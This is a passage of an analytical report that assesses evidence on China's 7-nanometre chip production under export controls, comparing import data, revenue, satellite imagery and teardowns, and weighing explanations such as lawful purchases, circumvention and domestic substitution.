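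TechInsights' *Equipment Import Growth Slows but Concentrates in Major Fab Locations* (2026) used import patterns to show that Chinese buyers adjust their sources when prices, policies or export restrictions change. Chinese import figures by province add some detail, but Shanghai contains both SMIC South and many ordinary fabs, so its total cannot show which of them received a machine.

**Company revenue** is more reliable because auditors check it, but it measures something different from imports. The three big American toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion from China in their 2025 financial years. China's equipment imports from the United States, Singapore and Malaysia came to about $11 billion, even though those totals include other companies' products. Toolmakers also ship from other countries and charge for services that never pass through customs, so the gap of at least $8 billion is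 not evidence of smuggling.

Revenue by shipping destination includes sales to foreign-owned fabs in China. Press reports also often mix different measures. For example, some articles give China's 33 per cent share of ASML's 2025 system sales as its share of total revenue, which was 29 per cent.

**Market-share figures** for new purchases can be mistaken for shares of the equipment already in use. Tom's Hardware reported, citing DIGITIMES, that Chinese tools rose from 25 to 35 per cent of the equipment in use at Chinese fabs in a single year. That is hard to believe, because if a year's purchases added a fifth to the existing stock, about 85 per cent of them would have had to be Chinese. The figure almost certainly describes new purchases, as the Chinese industry association's estimate does. Taking it literally would greatly overstate how far Chinese tools have replaced foreign ones.

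**Reports from anonymous sources** provide much of what is known about individual fabs, and their record is mixed. Reuters' sources revealed the 7-nanometre work at Hua Hong in March 2026, and the US government acted against two of the company's sites the next month. But sources disagreed about who builds the new Chinese scanner and how many exist, and the 2024 report that the Dutch would limit ASML's servicing did not come true. Officials and companies also have reasons to leak while Congress is debating a bill.

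**Satellite images** show a fab's size, when construction finished, and its power and cooling equipment. They can confirm that an unlisted plant stands beside a listed one, and a covered bridge between two fabs would suggest that wafers move between them. They can't show which machines are inside. US officials presumably have better images than the public, yet they acted on a belief that the two Hua Hong sites might make advanced chips. Newsmax noted that it can be difficult to pinpoint which factories make them.

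Teardowns are the best physical evidence because anyone with the right equipment can repeat them. They show line spacing and transistor density, and often which company made the chip. They do not show how many chips SMIC threw away, who owned the scanner, or whether its parts were legal. They are also usually limited to products an analyst can buy, so they come months after the wafers were made.

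The Select Committee recommended measures that would produce better evidence. It wants toolmakers to sell only to the final user, report exports to the Bureau and fit machines with location tracking, and it wants Congress to reward whistleblowers. Location tracking would help most with whole machines, but it would not reveal wafers moved between fabs or a laser chamber fitted to a different scanner.

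### What explains current output

Every wafer passes through hundreds of steps on different machines, so the four explanations cannot be given shares that add up to 100 per cent. It makes more sense to ask how many of China's 7-nanometre wafers depend on each.

| Explanation | What it provides to 7-nanometre lines | Wafers that depend on it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlasting | American tools from before October 2022 and ASML's newer scanners | Nearly all | High |
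| Permitted purchase | Servicing by ASML and Tokyo Electron, and later allied tools | Nearly all | High |
| Circumvention | Unlicensed implanters, and possibly parts or diverted machines | Probably some; the upper limit is unknown | High that it happened, low on its scale |
| Substitution | Replacement parts and a few Chinese tools | Few at the hardest steps, perhaps many through parts | Medium |

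For lithography, the evidence points to lawful imports. Tom's Hardware writes that China's installed ASML machines produce all of its advanced chips. Nikkei Asia quotes a supply chain executive who says most Chinese production lines still use ASML or Nikon scanners. The balance sheet adds up without any hidden scanners. The engineer @lithos_graphein also credits the Western tools that Chinese fabs could still buy, and operating practices that most Western companies would not accept. It is uncertain whether SMIC South uses any NXT:1980i scanners that other fabs bought. If it does, part of this output could be circumvention even though the imports were legal.

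Permitted purchases matter more than the age of China's lithography machines suggests, because ASML services them. Little or none of China's current lithography is outlasting controls in the strict sense of running without foreign help. SMIC's American equipment is a better example of outlasting.

Chinese scanners have still replaced almost no foreign ones at 7 nanometres. The first Chinese immersion scanners, which TrendForce reported would go to SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong in 2026, are still in testing. Chinese equipment has a larger share in memory, particularly at YMTC's newest fab, while CXMT probably relies more on purchases that the controls permit.

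Circumvention could be occurring through the supply of American spare parts. Since Lam's engineers left, SMIC could have met its needs lawfully from stockpiles, licensed exports or Chinese copies. An industry executive told Nikkei Asia that Chinese companies are also reusing consumable parts from one machine to repair others, which requires no imports. But an unlisted affiliate could order parts from Lam for its own chambers and carry some across the street to SMIC. No public evidence shows how much of this happens, and small parts are much easier to move unnoticed than a scanner.
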